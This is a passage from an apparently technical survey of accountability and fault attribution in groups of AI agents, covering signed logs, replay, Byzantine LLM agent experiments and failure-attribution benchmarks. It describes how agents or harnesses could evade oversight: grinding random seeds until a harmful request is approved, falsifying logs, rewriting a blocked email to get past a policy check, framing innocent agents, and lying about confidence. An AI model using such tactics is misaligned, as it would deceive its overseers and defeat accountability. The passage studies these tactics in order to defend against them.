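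The result on omission faults is compatible with the theorem by Civit and colleagues that silence never proves a fault on a network without firm time limits, because Haeberlen and Kuznetsov allow a detector to accuse an honest agent as long as it withdraws the accusation later. An accusation that can be withdrawn is enough for PeerReview's "suspected" verdict, but not for a proof of culpability. Detecting omissions also takes more messages. If all honest agents must agree on which agents are at fault, the number of extra messages per original message grows with the square of the group's size. For commission faults, it grows only in proportion to the group's size.

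Neither class includes a bad decision that the protocol allows. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a shared storage system whose users declare how much space they will contribute. PeerReview can expose a user who uses the system without contributing only if the rules set a minimum contribution. It also can't detect a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, because checking the report requires outside information, such as readings from nearby stations. PeerReview would also miss Agent A's misjudgement of the permission change.

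### Cheaper records for consensus protocols

PeerReview records every message because it isn't designed for any particular protocol. A system built for one protocol can record much less. Sheng and colleagues built their forensic method into a client program for the Diem cryptocurrency and added a dashboard. When the client detects two conflicting decisions, it requests the agents' records and assembles the proof. It needs no separate log because LibraBFT's blocks already contain the evidence. Sheng and colleagues released the code and reported in 2021 that Diem was considering deploying it.

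Many companies use simpler protocols, such as Raft, that tolerate crashes but not Byzantine agents, so a single Byzantine agent can cause a disagreement. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) modifies such protocols so that an auditor with access to the agents' records can prove the guilt of at least one culprit after a disagreement. The modified protocols can't guarantee proof against more than one, because a disagreement may have only one culprit.

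In Tang and colleagues' version of Raft, the leader signs each new log entry, and the other agents sign it when they accept it. Each entry's hash depends on the earlier entries, so the signatures on one entry cover the whole log before it. On four machines with 256-byte messages, this version reached 87.8% of ordinary Raft's peak throughput, and requests took 44 milliseconds (46%) longer. Tang and colleagues also added it to OpenCBDC, open-source software for a central bank's digital currency. Over a wide-area network, the modified OpenCBDC reached 97.8% of its usual throughput, and delays were about 14% longer. They calculate that their version of Raft adds 58% less communication than PeerReview when agents copy log entries, even if PeerReview's agents don't audit each other.

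*ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2023) uses proofs of faults to repair a group while it is running. Agents compare the signed messages they have received. If they find two conflicting messages from the same agent, they remove that agent, lower the quorum and continue. Suppose ten agents start with a quorum of seven. An ordinary protocol tolerates three Byzantine agents. ZLB can tolerate three agents that sign conflicting votes plus three that stay silent, because the four honest agents can decide by themselves once they have removed the three that signed conflicting votes.

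In ZLB, a coalition of more than half the group can still cause a temporary disagreement. The honest agents then remove enough culprits to reach agreement again, and the culprits' deposits cover the losses. On 90 machines across several continents, ZLB outperformed HotStuff by a factor of 5.6, but the two systems differ in many ways, so this figure doesn't measure how much recording evidence slows ZLB. Automatic removal works only against agents whose faults can be proved. ZLB would have removed agent B and kept A and C.

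Special hardware can prevent equivocation. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a network card that attaches an authentication code and an ever-increasing counter to each outgoing message. Even an attacker who controls the rest of the machine can't make the card approve two different messages with the same counter. A group with such cards needs only 2t + 1 agents to tolerate t Byzantine ones. Giantsidi and colleagues rebuilt PeerReview and three other systems on these cards, with up to six times the throughput of versions that rely on secure areas in ordinary processors. Anyone who relies on the evidence has to trust the card's manufacturer and supply chain.

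### Why replay fails for language models

Replay works only if correct software always produces the same output from the same inputs. Many ordinary programs need small changes to meet this condition. Haeberlen and colleagues had to write a 467-line patch for the Linux kernel to make their file server repeatable.

Language models are a much harder case. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Two copies of the same model can therefore give different verdicts on the same request. A witness that treated every difference as proof of a fault would wrongly identify honest agents as faulty.

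Repeating the replay doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an agent logged an approval, but the model approves the same request only once in 1,000 replays. The agent may well have replaced the model's real answer. But an honest agent that handled 10,000 requests of this kind would log about ten such approvals. Repeated replays therefore give an investigator good evidence, but they don't meet the standard for proof of culpability.

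One remedy is to record the random choices. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, so a witness with the same seed gets the same numbers. PeerReview stores seeds with an agent's saved state. But a misaligned agent that controls its own seed can keep trying new ones until the model gives the answer the agent wants. If the model approves a harmful request 5% of the time, this takes 20 attempts on average, and a replay with the successful seed will produce the same approval. So somebody else has to choose the seed, or the agent has to commit to one before it sees the request.

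The witness also needs exactly the same model, instructions, documents and tool versions. The log can include a hash of the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. The witness can use the hash to check that it has the right version, but it can't run the replay unless the developer gives it the weights.

Even with the same weights and seed, a model may not reproduce its original answer. A server often processes several requests together, and which requests share a batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. Because the server rounds after each addition, a different order can slightly change the result and sometimes change the token. Du and Chen (2026) warn in *Audita* that this can happen even with software designed to make results independent of the batch, so they replay requests one at a time on an otherwise idle server. For a replay to match exactly, the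 company would probably have to generate the original answer under the same conditions, which would be expensive for everyday work.

When a model runs on a provider's servers and the auditor can't control these conditions, Du and Chen repeat the replay many times. They report a range of likely results and a measure of how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones.

A company can also avoid running the model again by logging the model's answers and replaying only the ordinary software around it, with those answers as inputs. The witness can then check whether the agent followed the protocol and voted in line with the logged answer, but it has to trust that the log records the model's answer correctly.

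### Protecting a log without replaying it

Unless someone repeats the agent's work, an investigator depends heavily on the log being accurate and complete. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a program that sits between an agent and the computer it works on. The agent must submit its actions to PunkGo, which checks the agent's permissions and logs what it does.

PunkGo stores the log in a *Merkle tree*. It hashes the entries in pairs and keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the *root*, remains. Anyone with the root can use a short list of other hashes to check that an entry belongs to the log. For a log of 10,000 entries, this list is 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. The median delay per action was under 1.3 milliseconds, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions per second.

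This protects the log from the agent but not from the computer's owner. Zhang acknowledges that a user with full control of the machine could stop PunkGo, rewrite the log and build a new tree. Possible defences include running PunkGo on trusted hardware and regularly sending the root to an outside party, who can then tell if the owner later changes any entries covered by that root.

An unaltered log may still lack what an investigator needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets five conditions for a useful audit, which must be able to establish what an agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a human to approve the new version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, the investigator can't tell whether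 the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy.

Nian and colleagues also point out that one missing field can make a class of rules impossible to check. If a log doesn't record approvals, nobody can use it to check whether agents obeyed a rule that requires approval, however many other events it contains. In their tests, checking actions before they took effect and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. This suggests that speed is not a serious obstacle for agents whose models take hundreds of milliseconds or more to respond. The timing result doesn't show how often such a record would identify the faulty agent.

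### From broken rules to responsibility for harm

PeerReview can show that an agent broke a rule, but not whether this caused any harm. Du and Chen's system, Audita, also combines signed records with replay, but uses replay to find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

Each message in Audita records the earlier messages it responds to and the effect its author intends. After an accident, the company defines the harmful outcome, and Audita traces the messages that led to it. It discards commands whose intended effect never happened. For the rest, it calculates a grade of responsibility based on Chockler and Halpern's measure. It then reruns the events without each supposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set amount. A missing action, such as a supervisor's failure to order a stop, can also count as a cause.

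Audita labels an agent culpable only if the agent violated a duty that the company had registered in advance and that violation contributed to the harm. In the permission case, A, B and C all have a grade of 1, but Audita would label only B culpable unless the company had also registered a duty that A or C violated.

Distinguishing between causing harm and being culpable protects agents from being framed. Suppose a malicious agent secretly decides to issue a harmful command only if an innocent agent has sent a certain routine message, then cites that message as its reason. If Audita removes the message and reruns the events, the harm disappears, so the innocent agent gets a grade of 1. All the signatures are valid and the replay is correct. The innocent agent avoids a finding of culpability only because it violated no duty.

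Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems. Its errors in assigning responsibility were about a third as large as those of a language model acting as judge. It also recovered the correct grades exactly in simulated incidents based on public records of robot accidents. Du and Chen planted the causes of these incidents, so the result shows that Audita measures what they designed it to measure, but not whether a court or an insurer would agree with its grades.

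These findings depend on assumptions about the records. Agents must influence each other only through recorded messages, and nobody may steal a signing key.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody used a particular private key to sign particular data. Further evidence is needed to connect the key to an operator and the signed data to a model. Seven keys may also belong to one operator running seven copies of a model. An exposed agent could return with a new key, so PeerReview requires each key to belong to a unique and lasting identity.

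Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, try to establish which company released an output when agents from different companies pass tasks to each other. The software that runs the model signs a hash of each output with a key the model can't access, and a list of approved keys links each key to a company. An outsider can then identify the company, provided its software signs honestly and nobody has stolen the key. The signature doesn't show whether the output was safe or whether an attacker had manipulated the model.

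They also record who passed the task to whom. If only the contractor has to sign the record of a handover, an attacker who steals the contractor's key can forge a record showing that a client ordered a harmful action. Requiring both companies to sign means the attacker needs the client's key as well. In a test with 30 tasks, all the genuine records passed the check, and a forged one signed with only the contractor's key failed. The records raised the average time per task from 770.8 to 813.1 milliseconds, or about 5%.

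A company could still sign a false record with its own key. In security research, *non-repudiation* means that a party can't later deny having sent or received a message. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, extend the term to computer experiments. They require a tamper-evident record that ties a reported result to a specific computation and that the researcher can't later alter or deny. An equivalent record for an agent would tie a vote to a specific run of a specific model, and the operator couldn't later alter or deny it.

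Keita and Homan insist that an independent service hold the signing key, because researchers with the key could sign whatever they liked. Liu and Yu leave the key with the company that runs the agent, so their records would not meet this standard.

An independent service can also count repeated attempts. Keita and Homan propose one that registers every run it observes, including those that fail or stop early. If an operator ran a model 20 times to get one approval, the record would show 20 runs. But the service would miss any runs made outside it, and a compromised operating system could feed it false information.

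### Who can check what the log leaves out

Even a genuine signature on a vote doesn't show what the model received before it answered. The program that runs a model as an agent, called its *harness*, assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. A vote may include a hash of the full evidence package, as He and Yu propose, but the harness may have cut an important paragraph before passing the package to the model. An investigator who reads the full package could then blame the model for ignoring something it never received.

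Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had no such protection, and three had an append-only log written by the framework itself. A language model classified the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another company gave the same classification for 15 of the 16. Human reviewers did not check this particular finding.

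A hash chain can't detect entries that were already false when the harness wrote them. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider and then made the harness falsify its records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

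Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and requested a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made, with no indication that anything was missing.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 logs and asked language models and people to judge whether somebody had altered them. Two of the models spotted 49% of the altered logs. A third spotted 85%, but also wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, spotted 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

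Comparing the log with an independent record worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model, and of the programs the harness ran. They treated ledger entries missing from the log as omissions, and log entries missing from the ledger as suspect. With rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

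The ledger is useful to an outsider only if someone other than the suspect controls it. A company that ran both the harness and the ledger could falsify both. The model's provider could supply an independent copy, and in the same tests, its stored copies of the calls matched the ledger byte for byte. But a provider may have reasons to dispute what its model received or answered, especially if the model is under suspicion.

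## Experiments with language-model agents that must agree

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the faulty agents, so they know for certain which agents were at fault. An investigator working from logs seldom does. The researchers could therefore check whether each accusation was correct, but most experiments with language-model agents measure only whether the group still reaches a good decision.

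### A number game that often stalls

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of agents try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. No number was better than any other, so the game tested only whether the agents could agree. Each honest agent starts with a random number, and a round goes as follows:

1. Every agent proposes a number and gives its reasons, and all the others see the same message.
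2. Each agent reads the proposals and votes to stop or to continue.
3. The game ends if at least two-thirds of all agents vote to stop. Otherwise a new round begins, up to a limit of 50.

The group reaches *valid consensus* if all honest agents end with the same number and at least one of them started with it.

The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small open models, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. In 600 runs with no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Groups on Qwen3-14B agreed in 75.4% of runs when their prompt contained no warning about Byzantine agents, but in 59.1% when it said that some might be present. The warned groups also took about twice as long.

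Without Byzantine agents, ordinary software could reach agreement at once by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round. The failures therefore come from how the models play, and the gap between the two model sizes suggests that stronger models would do better.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, all running Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number of Byzantine agents. A prompt told the Byzantine agents to keep the others from agreeing while appearing cooperative. They could propose any number and give false reasons, but they had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't equivocate. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the success rate. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number.

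A lone saboteur can't keep the group from stopping just by withholding its own vote, because a group of nine needs only six votes to stop and has eight honest agents. It also has to keep some of the honest agents from voting to stop. Three or four saboteurs have an easier job, because a group of 11 or 12 needs eight votes. If no saboteur votes to stop, all eight honest agents must.

Stalls leave investigators the least evidence of any failure. Even a complete, signed record of the game would not prove who was at fault, because Byzantine agents propose numbers and vote to continue, and honest agents may do both too. Honest agents did so in the many runs that stalled without any Byzantine agent. Berdoz and colleagues did not test whether anyone could identify the Byzantine agents from the record.

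### Discarding the most extreme proposals

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, played a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. They told some Byzantine agents to push the group towards high numbers and others towards low ones. The game ran for a fixed number of rounds and counted as a success if all honest agents ended on the same number, whatever it was. As they added Byzantine agents, the groups agreed less often. Groups failed even with fewer than eight Byzantine agents, a range in which existing algorithms can guarantee agreement.

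Anand and Pappas then filtered the proposals before the agents saw them. In a group expected to have up to b Byzantine agents, the filter deletes the b lowest and the b highest proposals. With the filter, the groups agreed in nearly every run. The filter made little difference in a second experiment, where each agent heard from only some of the others, because with few Byzantine agents those groups usually agreed even without it.

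The filter deletes proposals without identifying which ones come from Byzantine agents. It deletes 2b proposals, and at most b of them can come from Byzantine agents, so at least half of the deleted proposals are honest. In one test, Anand and Pappas configured the filter for six Byzantine agents but included none, so it deleted 12 honest proposals for each agent in every round. The groups still agreed in all ten runs, compared with six out of ten without the filter.

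Deleting honest proposals does no harm in this game, because the remaining numbers work just as well, but it could do harm in a vote on a real request. In the permission case, A, B and C approved the harmful change and D rejected it. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, a filter designed for one Byzantine agent deletes one of the approvals and D's rejection, which was the only correct vote, leaving two approvals.

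The filter also kept working with more Byzantine agents than the theory allows. Anand and Pappas explain that these agents proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes, and that nobody had told them about the filter. A Byzantine agent that proposed numbers within the range of the honest agents' proposals could get past it.

A filter like this reduces the influence of suspicious messages without identifying a faulty agent. To identify one, the group would have to conclude that a specific agent is faulty and carry that conclusion into the next round.

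### Weighting answers by confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, try to give more influence to agents that are likely to be right. Their method, CP-WBFT, works in four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question.
2. A *probe* assigns the answer a confidence between 0 and 1. The simpler probe just asks the agent how confident it is. The other reads the numbers inside the model while it produces the answer, and a small classifier trained on right and wrong answers estimates whether this one is right.
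3. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher than its own.
4. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

Because the last step uses an average, one agent with a confidence of 0.9 outvotes six that agree with each other at 0.8.

Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT can tolerate six Byzantine agents out of seven. They tested the internal probe with one honest agent running Llama 3.1 8B and six "Byzantine" agents running the older Llama 3 8B. Only one of the seven initial answers was right. When every agent could talk to every other, all seven reached the right answer, on school mathematics and on questions about whether a request is safe to answer.

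The simpler probe did worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the honest agent and six copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, the fully connected group answered nine of ten mathematics questions correctly but only three of ten safety questions.

### Does this beat the classical threshold?

The system in the experiment tolerated six Byzantine agents out of seven, whereas a classical protocol for seven agents tolerates two on a partially synchronous network. This result doesn't contradict the theorems, because the experiment leaves out nearly everything that makes Byzantine agents dangerous.

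The six "Byzantine" agents were weaker models answering as well as they could. They didn't coordinate, send different messages to different agents, or deliberately misreport their confidence. Many of their answers were correct. In the mathematics test with GPT-3.5-turbo, 70% of the initial answers in the fully connected group were right, so the six must have been right at least about 65% of the time, even if the honest agent never made a mistake.

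The choice of questions also favoured the method. Zheng and colleagues used ten questions per task and picked them because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong, so the group only had to recognise the stronger model's answer to be right.

The task also differs from the consensus problem that Dwork and colleagues defined. In that problem, an agent cannot check whether "approve" or "reject" is right and relies entirely on what the others report, so enough liars can make any outcome look legitimate. A competent agent can solve a mathematics problem alone, however many of its neighbours are wrong. Agreement is also trivial when only one agent is honest, because there is no other honest agent for it to disagree with.

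The experiment therefore measures how well a group can recognise a good answer. This is useful, but it provides little evidence about requests on which competent agents disagree.

### When an agent lies about its confidence

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested CP-WBFT against a lying agent that gives a weak model's answer and claims a confidence of 1.0. No average confidence can exceed 1.0, so the other agents adopt the answer and the group chooses it.

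Their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus or SAC, ignores what agents claim about themselves. In each of six rounds, an agent does the following:

1. It asks its own model to score its current answer and each neighbour's answer between 0 and 1.
2. It looks at the neighbours that scored lower than its own answer and drops up to three of them, starting with the lowest.
3. It reconsiders its answer in the light of the remaining ones, and may keep it.

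Agents need enough neighbours for this, or dropping three could cut them off from the group.

The table shows how often the strong agents were right before and after the exchange, in groups where every agent could talk to every other. The groups in the first four rows had four strong agents, two weaker honest agents and one liar. The group in the last row had four strong agents and three liars.

| Test | Strong model | With CP-WBFT | With SAC |
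|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition mathematics problems (MATH) | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics contest | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

One liar among seven agents was enough to make CP-WBFT fail, which casts further doubt on the claim about six. Reading confidence from inside the model would make it harder to lie about, but only if someone trustworthy runs the probe. If an agent runs on another company's computer, its owner could still have it report any confidence value.

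The last row is the most relevant to current systems because GPT-5.6 Sol is a 2026 model. With SAC, a majority of the honest agents ended up right on 93.3% of the problems, compared with 10.0% with CP-WBFT. But all four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had solved every problem before any discussion, and four out of seven is a majority, so a simple vote on the first answers would have scored 100%. Discussion made the strong agents slightly worse here, as it did in three of the other four rows. The weaker honest agents improved, for example from 42% to 55% on MATH-500.

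The comparison also favours SAC because the liars falsified the one number that SAC ignores and otherwise repeated a weak model's answers. They did not try to write wrong answers that a strong model would score highly.

SAC can easily penalise honest agents. In a group with one liar, an agent that drops three neighbours must drop at least two honest ones. Lee and colleagues may not regard this as a mistake, because they would also count the two weaker agents as Byzantine, but those agents followed the protocol and sometimes had the right answer. Lee and colleagues don't report how often agents dropped a correct answer, but they warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and keep its own wrong answer.

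The group never forms a shared view of who is faulty. Each agent keeps its own scores and calculates new ones every round, so agent 1 may drop agent 5 while agent 2 relies on it.

### Scoring answers with a panel of judges

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system in which *worker* agents answer the question independently. Separate *evaluator* agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria: whether it contradicts known facts, invents facts, departs from the instructions, departs from the context, or reasons badly. The group chooses the answer with the highest combined score.

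DecentLLMs combines the scores with a *geometric median*. Each evaluator's five scores for an answer define a point in five-dimensional space, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to these points. With only one criterion, it would be the ordinary median. Unlike an average, an ordinary median always stays within the range of the honest scores if most evaluators are honest, however extreme the other scores are.

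The workers ran on small open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, and the evaluators ran on stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose 71 correct answers, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a majority vote on a leader's proposal. But Jo and Park didn't run these votes. They assumed that the leader always proposes the lowest-ranked answer that could still win enough votes, so the voting scores are worst-case estimates rather than typical results.

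To test resistance to sabotage, Jo and Park had a Byzantine worker insert advertisements and change numbers in its answer. Byzantine evaluators gave that answer full marks and every other answer zero. In an example with eight honest evaluators, the group chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators. With seven, the Byzantine worker's answer won, even though honest evaluators were in the majority.

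A low score in this system is poor evidence against a worker. With three to six Byzantine evaluators, some honest workers' answers ranked below the saboteur's. Scores are also poor evidence against an evaluator. In the same example, o4-mini gave one correct answer 19 points out of 100, and Qwen3-32B gave it 100. Both evaluators were honest, but an investigator looking for outlying scores could suspect either.

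DecentLLMs stores the answers, scores and signatures on a blockchain, and Jo and Park suggest using these records later to decide which agents stay in the group. An outsider could use them to prove which score an evaluator gave, but not that the evaluator gave it in bad faith.

### Reducing influence and naming a culprit

The difference between reducing an agent's influence and identifying it as faulty matters most when the method wrongly flags an honest agent. If a filter ignores that agent for one round, the group loses one opinion and the agent is back in the next. Expelling the agent or making its operator pay compensation does lasting harm, and the accused will want to see the evidence. A method can therefore protect the group's decisions well without producing evidence a court could use.

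None of the four systems has a measured rate of penalising honest agents. The number filter's minimum rate follows from its design, but the other three would need a separate count of how often they reduce an honest agent's weight, and a measure of what the group loses as a result.

Identifying the faulty agent can also fail to help the group. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) describes a game in which four agents each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. The stag hunt succeeds only if all four take part, while an agent that hunts a hare always gets a small reward. Before each hunt, the agents announce what they intend to do. The experimenters replaced one agent with a script that always announces "stag" and then hunts a hare.

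In one published example, an honest agent running on the Mixtral model correctly worked out from the public record of the first round that Agent 2 had broken its word. In the second round, the honest agent promised to take part, as the other honest agents did, but then stopped cooperating because it couldn't remove Agent 2 and a stag hunt with a saboteur was bound to fail. An investigator who saw only the second round would find that the honest agent and the saboteur had broken the same promise.

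### An experiment that measures attribution

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) measures how often a system identifies the right agent. Its agents are much simpler than language models and learn by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. In one of two simulated games, they request shares of a limited resource, and a request close to the maximum counts as a violation. In the other, they decide how much to contribute to a common pot, and a contribution below a set minimum counts as a violation.

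The Adaptive Accountability Framework (AAF) logs the agents' actions and keeps a running total of how far the group's behaviour departs from normal. When the total passes a threshold, AAF raises an alarm. It then gives each agent a score that estimates its contribution to the violation, based roughly on whether the violation would still have happened without that agent's influence. AAF penalises the agents with the highest scores or changes how they behave.

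The study covers 87,480 simulated runs, including those of rival methods, mostly with groups of 10, 50 or 100 agents. In some runs, 5% or 10% of the agents turned Byzantine at step 200 of 2,000. AAF took a median of 71 steps to raise an alarm, and the middle half of the delays ranged from 39 to 177 steps. With 10% Byzantine agents, its top-ranked suspect was Byzantine 97% of the time.

This accuracy is encouraging, but it covers only the runs in which AAF produced a score, and Alqithami doesn't say how many did not. A group of 100 contains ten Byzantine agents, and ranking any one of them first counts as a success, so the figure doesn't show whether AAF would find the other nine. The figure also implies that an honest agent came first in about 3% of the scored runs. Alqithami reports no corresponding figure for honest agents lower on the list, or for groups without Byzantine agents, where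 every accusation is false.

In these games, AAF reduced the violation rate from 0.754 to 0.626 in groups of 50 agents that shared a resource and included no Byzantine agents. The improvement disappeared entirely when Alqithami switched off the attribution step, because AAF could no longer identify whose behaviour to correct.

The result may not carry over to agents that vote on requests. AAF traces breaches of a written rule, since a program can check whether an agent asked for too much of a resource, but nobody can write such a rule for an epistemic fault. The simulation also left out digital signatures, and Alqithami leaves for future work any test of saboteurs that fake causal links to shift the blame. AAF's ranking is therefore a statistical inference about who was responsible, and an outsider would have to trust it.

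### Planted saboteurs and misaligned agents

An experiment with planted saboteurs tests only the attacks its designers thought of, and sometimes not even those. Xu and Ounis had to withdraw a claim about their own protocol, which certifies an answer after comparing the agents' reasons. They had credited this comparison with keeping out attackers that the vote count had excluded. The comparison covers only agents that gave the same verdict. In the first tests, a program made every attacker aim for a different verdict from the one most honest agents gave, so the comparison was never tested against them. When attackers could read the honest votes first, none of their 100 proposals supported the honest agents' verdict.

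A larger doubt is whether these results apply to misaligned agents. The faulty agents in these experiments were prompted to misbehave, ran a fixed script, or were weaker models. An agent that acquired an unintended aim during training could behave quite differently.

An agent prompted to sabotage a group usually tries to make it fail from the first round. A misaligned agent may instead help the group work well, because it needs the group to approve one particular request. It could vote sensibly a thousand times before that request arrives. Any method that judges agents by their past conduct would then give it more influence than an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes.

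A prompted saboteur also has written instructions to sabotage the group, which an investigator with complete logs could read. An aim learned in training does not appear in any prompt, so an investigator would have to infer it from the agent's behaviour or the model's internals.

The number of faulty agents may also differ outside experiments. Experimenters choose how many saboteurs to plant, but if training gives a model a hidden aim, every copy may have it, just as copies can share a mistake. Trimming, scoring and medians work only if the number of faulty agents stays within some limit, and a group built from one misaligned model could exceed any such limit.

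A misaligned agent might also do less damage than a model with a well-written sabotage prompt, because it might pursue its aim clumsily or only now and then. These possibilities are untested, because none of these experiments included an agent that its developers had trained to be misaligned. Researchers could test them by training a model to pursue a hidden aim, placing it in a voting group, and asking investigators to work out which agent it is.

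## Benchmarks that ask which agent caused a failure

An engineer whose agents have failed at a real task usually has only a log and must work backwards from the bad result. Since 2025, researchers have collected logs of failed runs, each marked with the faulty agent and step, to test how accurate language models and other programs are at failure attribution.

### What counts as the decisive error

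Most of this work uses a definition from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which applies to the log of a failed task in which one agent acts at each step. A mistaken action is a *decisive error* if the task would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, keeping everything before it the same and letting the rest of the task follow from the correction. A log can contain several decisive errors, and the faulty agent is the one that made the earliest.

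Suppose a company asks three agents which region sold the most in the first quarter of 2024. The right answer is South.

1. The planner asks the researcher for the sales file and tells the checker to confirm its date.
2. The researcher opens the file for 2023 and reports that North sold the most.
3. The checker confirms the report without looking at the date.
4. The planner answers "North".

If the researcher had used the right file at step 2, the answer would have been South, so step 2 is a decisive error. Step 3 is another, because the checker would have sent the researcher back if it had noticed the date. At step 4 the planner relied on a report that the checker had confirmed, which few people would call a mistake. Step 2 is the earliest decisive error, so the researcher is the culprit.

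The definition covers only the correction of mistakes. Without this limit, a correction could have the planner answer "South" at step 1, and the first agent to act would be to blame for every failure. So someone has to judge which actions were mistakes and how much a correction may achieve.

TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), would attribute the failure to the checker instead, because it marks the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. When the researcher introduced the error by opening the wrong file, failure was not yet inevitable, because the checker had the job of catching such errors. It became inevitable when the checker missed the error.

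Human annotators' labels can differ from those the formal definition gives. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts read the logs and judge what had gone wrong. Under the guideline, the experts had to choose the agent first and, if several had made mistakes, take the one whose mistake was most serious. They then looked for the step. An expert who found the checker's lapse more serious than the researcher's would therefore mark step 3, although the formal definition gives step 2. The experts also had to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

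### The first results

The resulting benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. A program assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single task, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. The tasks are everyday questions that require browsing the web or reading files.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model as the investigator:

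- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model says which half of the log contains the error, then does the same with that half until one step remains.

Each method needs only the original question and the log, though the researchers also tried supplying the correct answer. When GPT-4o analyzed the logs, the best average scores were 53.5% for identifying the faulty agent and 14.2% for identifying the faulty step.

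These two figures come from different methods. The best result for the agent came from giving the model the whole log at once, which lets it compare the agents but makes it hard to pinpoint one moment in a long text. This method found the right step in only about 9% of cases. The best result for the step came from having the model read the log step by step, so that it had to judge each action before seeing the consequences. It found the right agent in only about 32% of cases.

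On the short logs, all three methods found the faulty step less often than random guessing, which finds it 19% of the time, when they weren't given the correct answer. On the longest logs, their step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

### Better methods and better models

Training a model for the job is one way to improve on this, but it takes many labelled logs, and the three experts needed 84 hours to label 184. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced more than 2,000 labelled logs automatically. For a failed task, a language model given the right answer corrects one action at a time, starting from the beginning of the log, and lets the system continue from there. The first action whose correction leads to success is labelled the decisive error. For a successful task, the program corrupts one action and lets the system continue. If the task then fails, the corrupted action is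 labelled the decisive error.

They then trained a small model with 8 billion parameters on these logs, rewarding it for naming the right agent and a step close to the right one. Without being given the correct answer to the task, the model identified the faulty step in 37.3% of the short logs in Who&When and 20.7% of the long ones, up from 5.6% and 3.5% before training. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model, did slightly better on the short logs and slightly worse on the long ones.

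On held-out logs from the same collection, the trained model found the faulty step in about 58% of mathematics tasks, 36% of general tasks and 19% of coding tasks. The same automatic procedure labelled both the training logs and the held-out logs, so these scores partly measure how well the model learned that procedure.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, use existing models without further training. Their method works in three stages:

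1. A language model lists the steps where something seems to have gone wrong.
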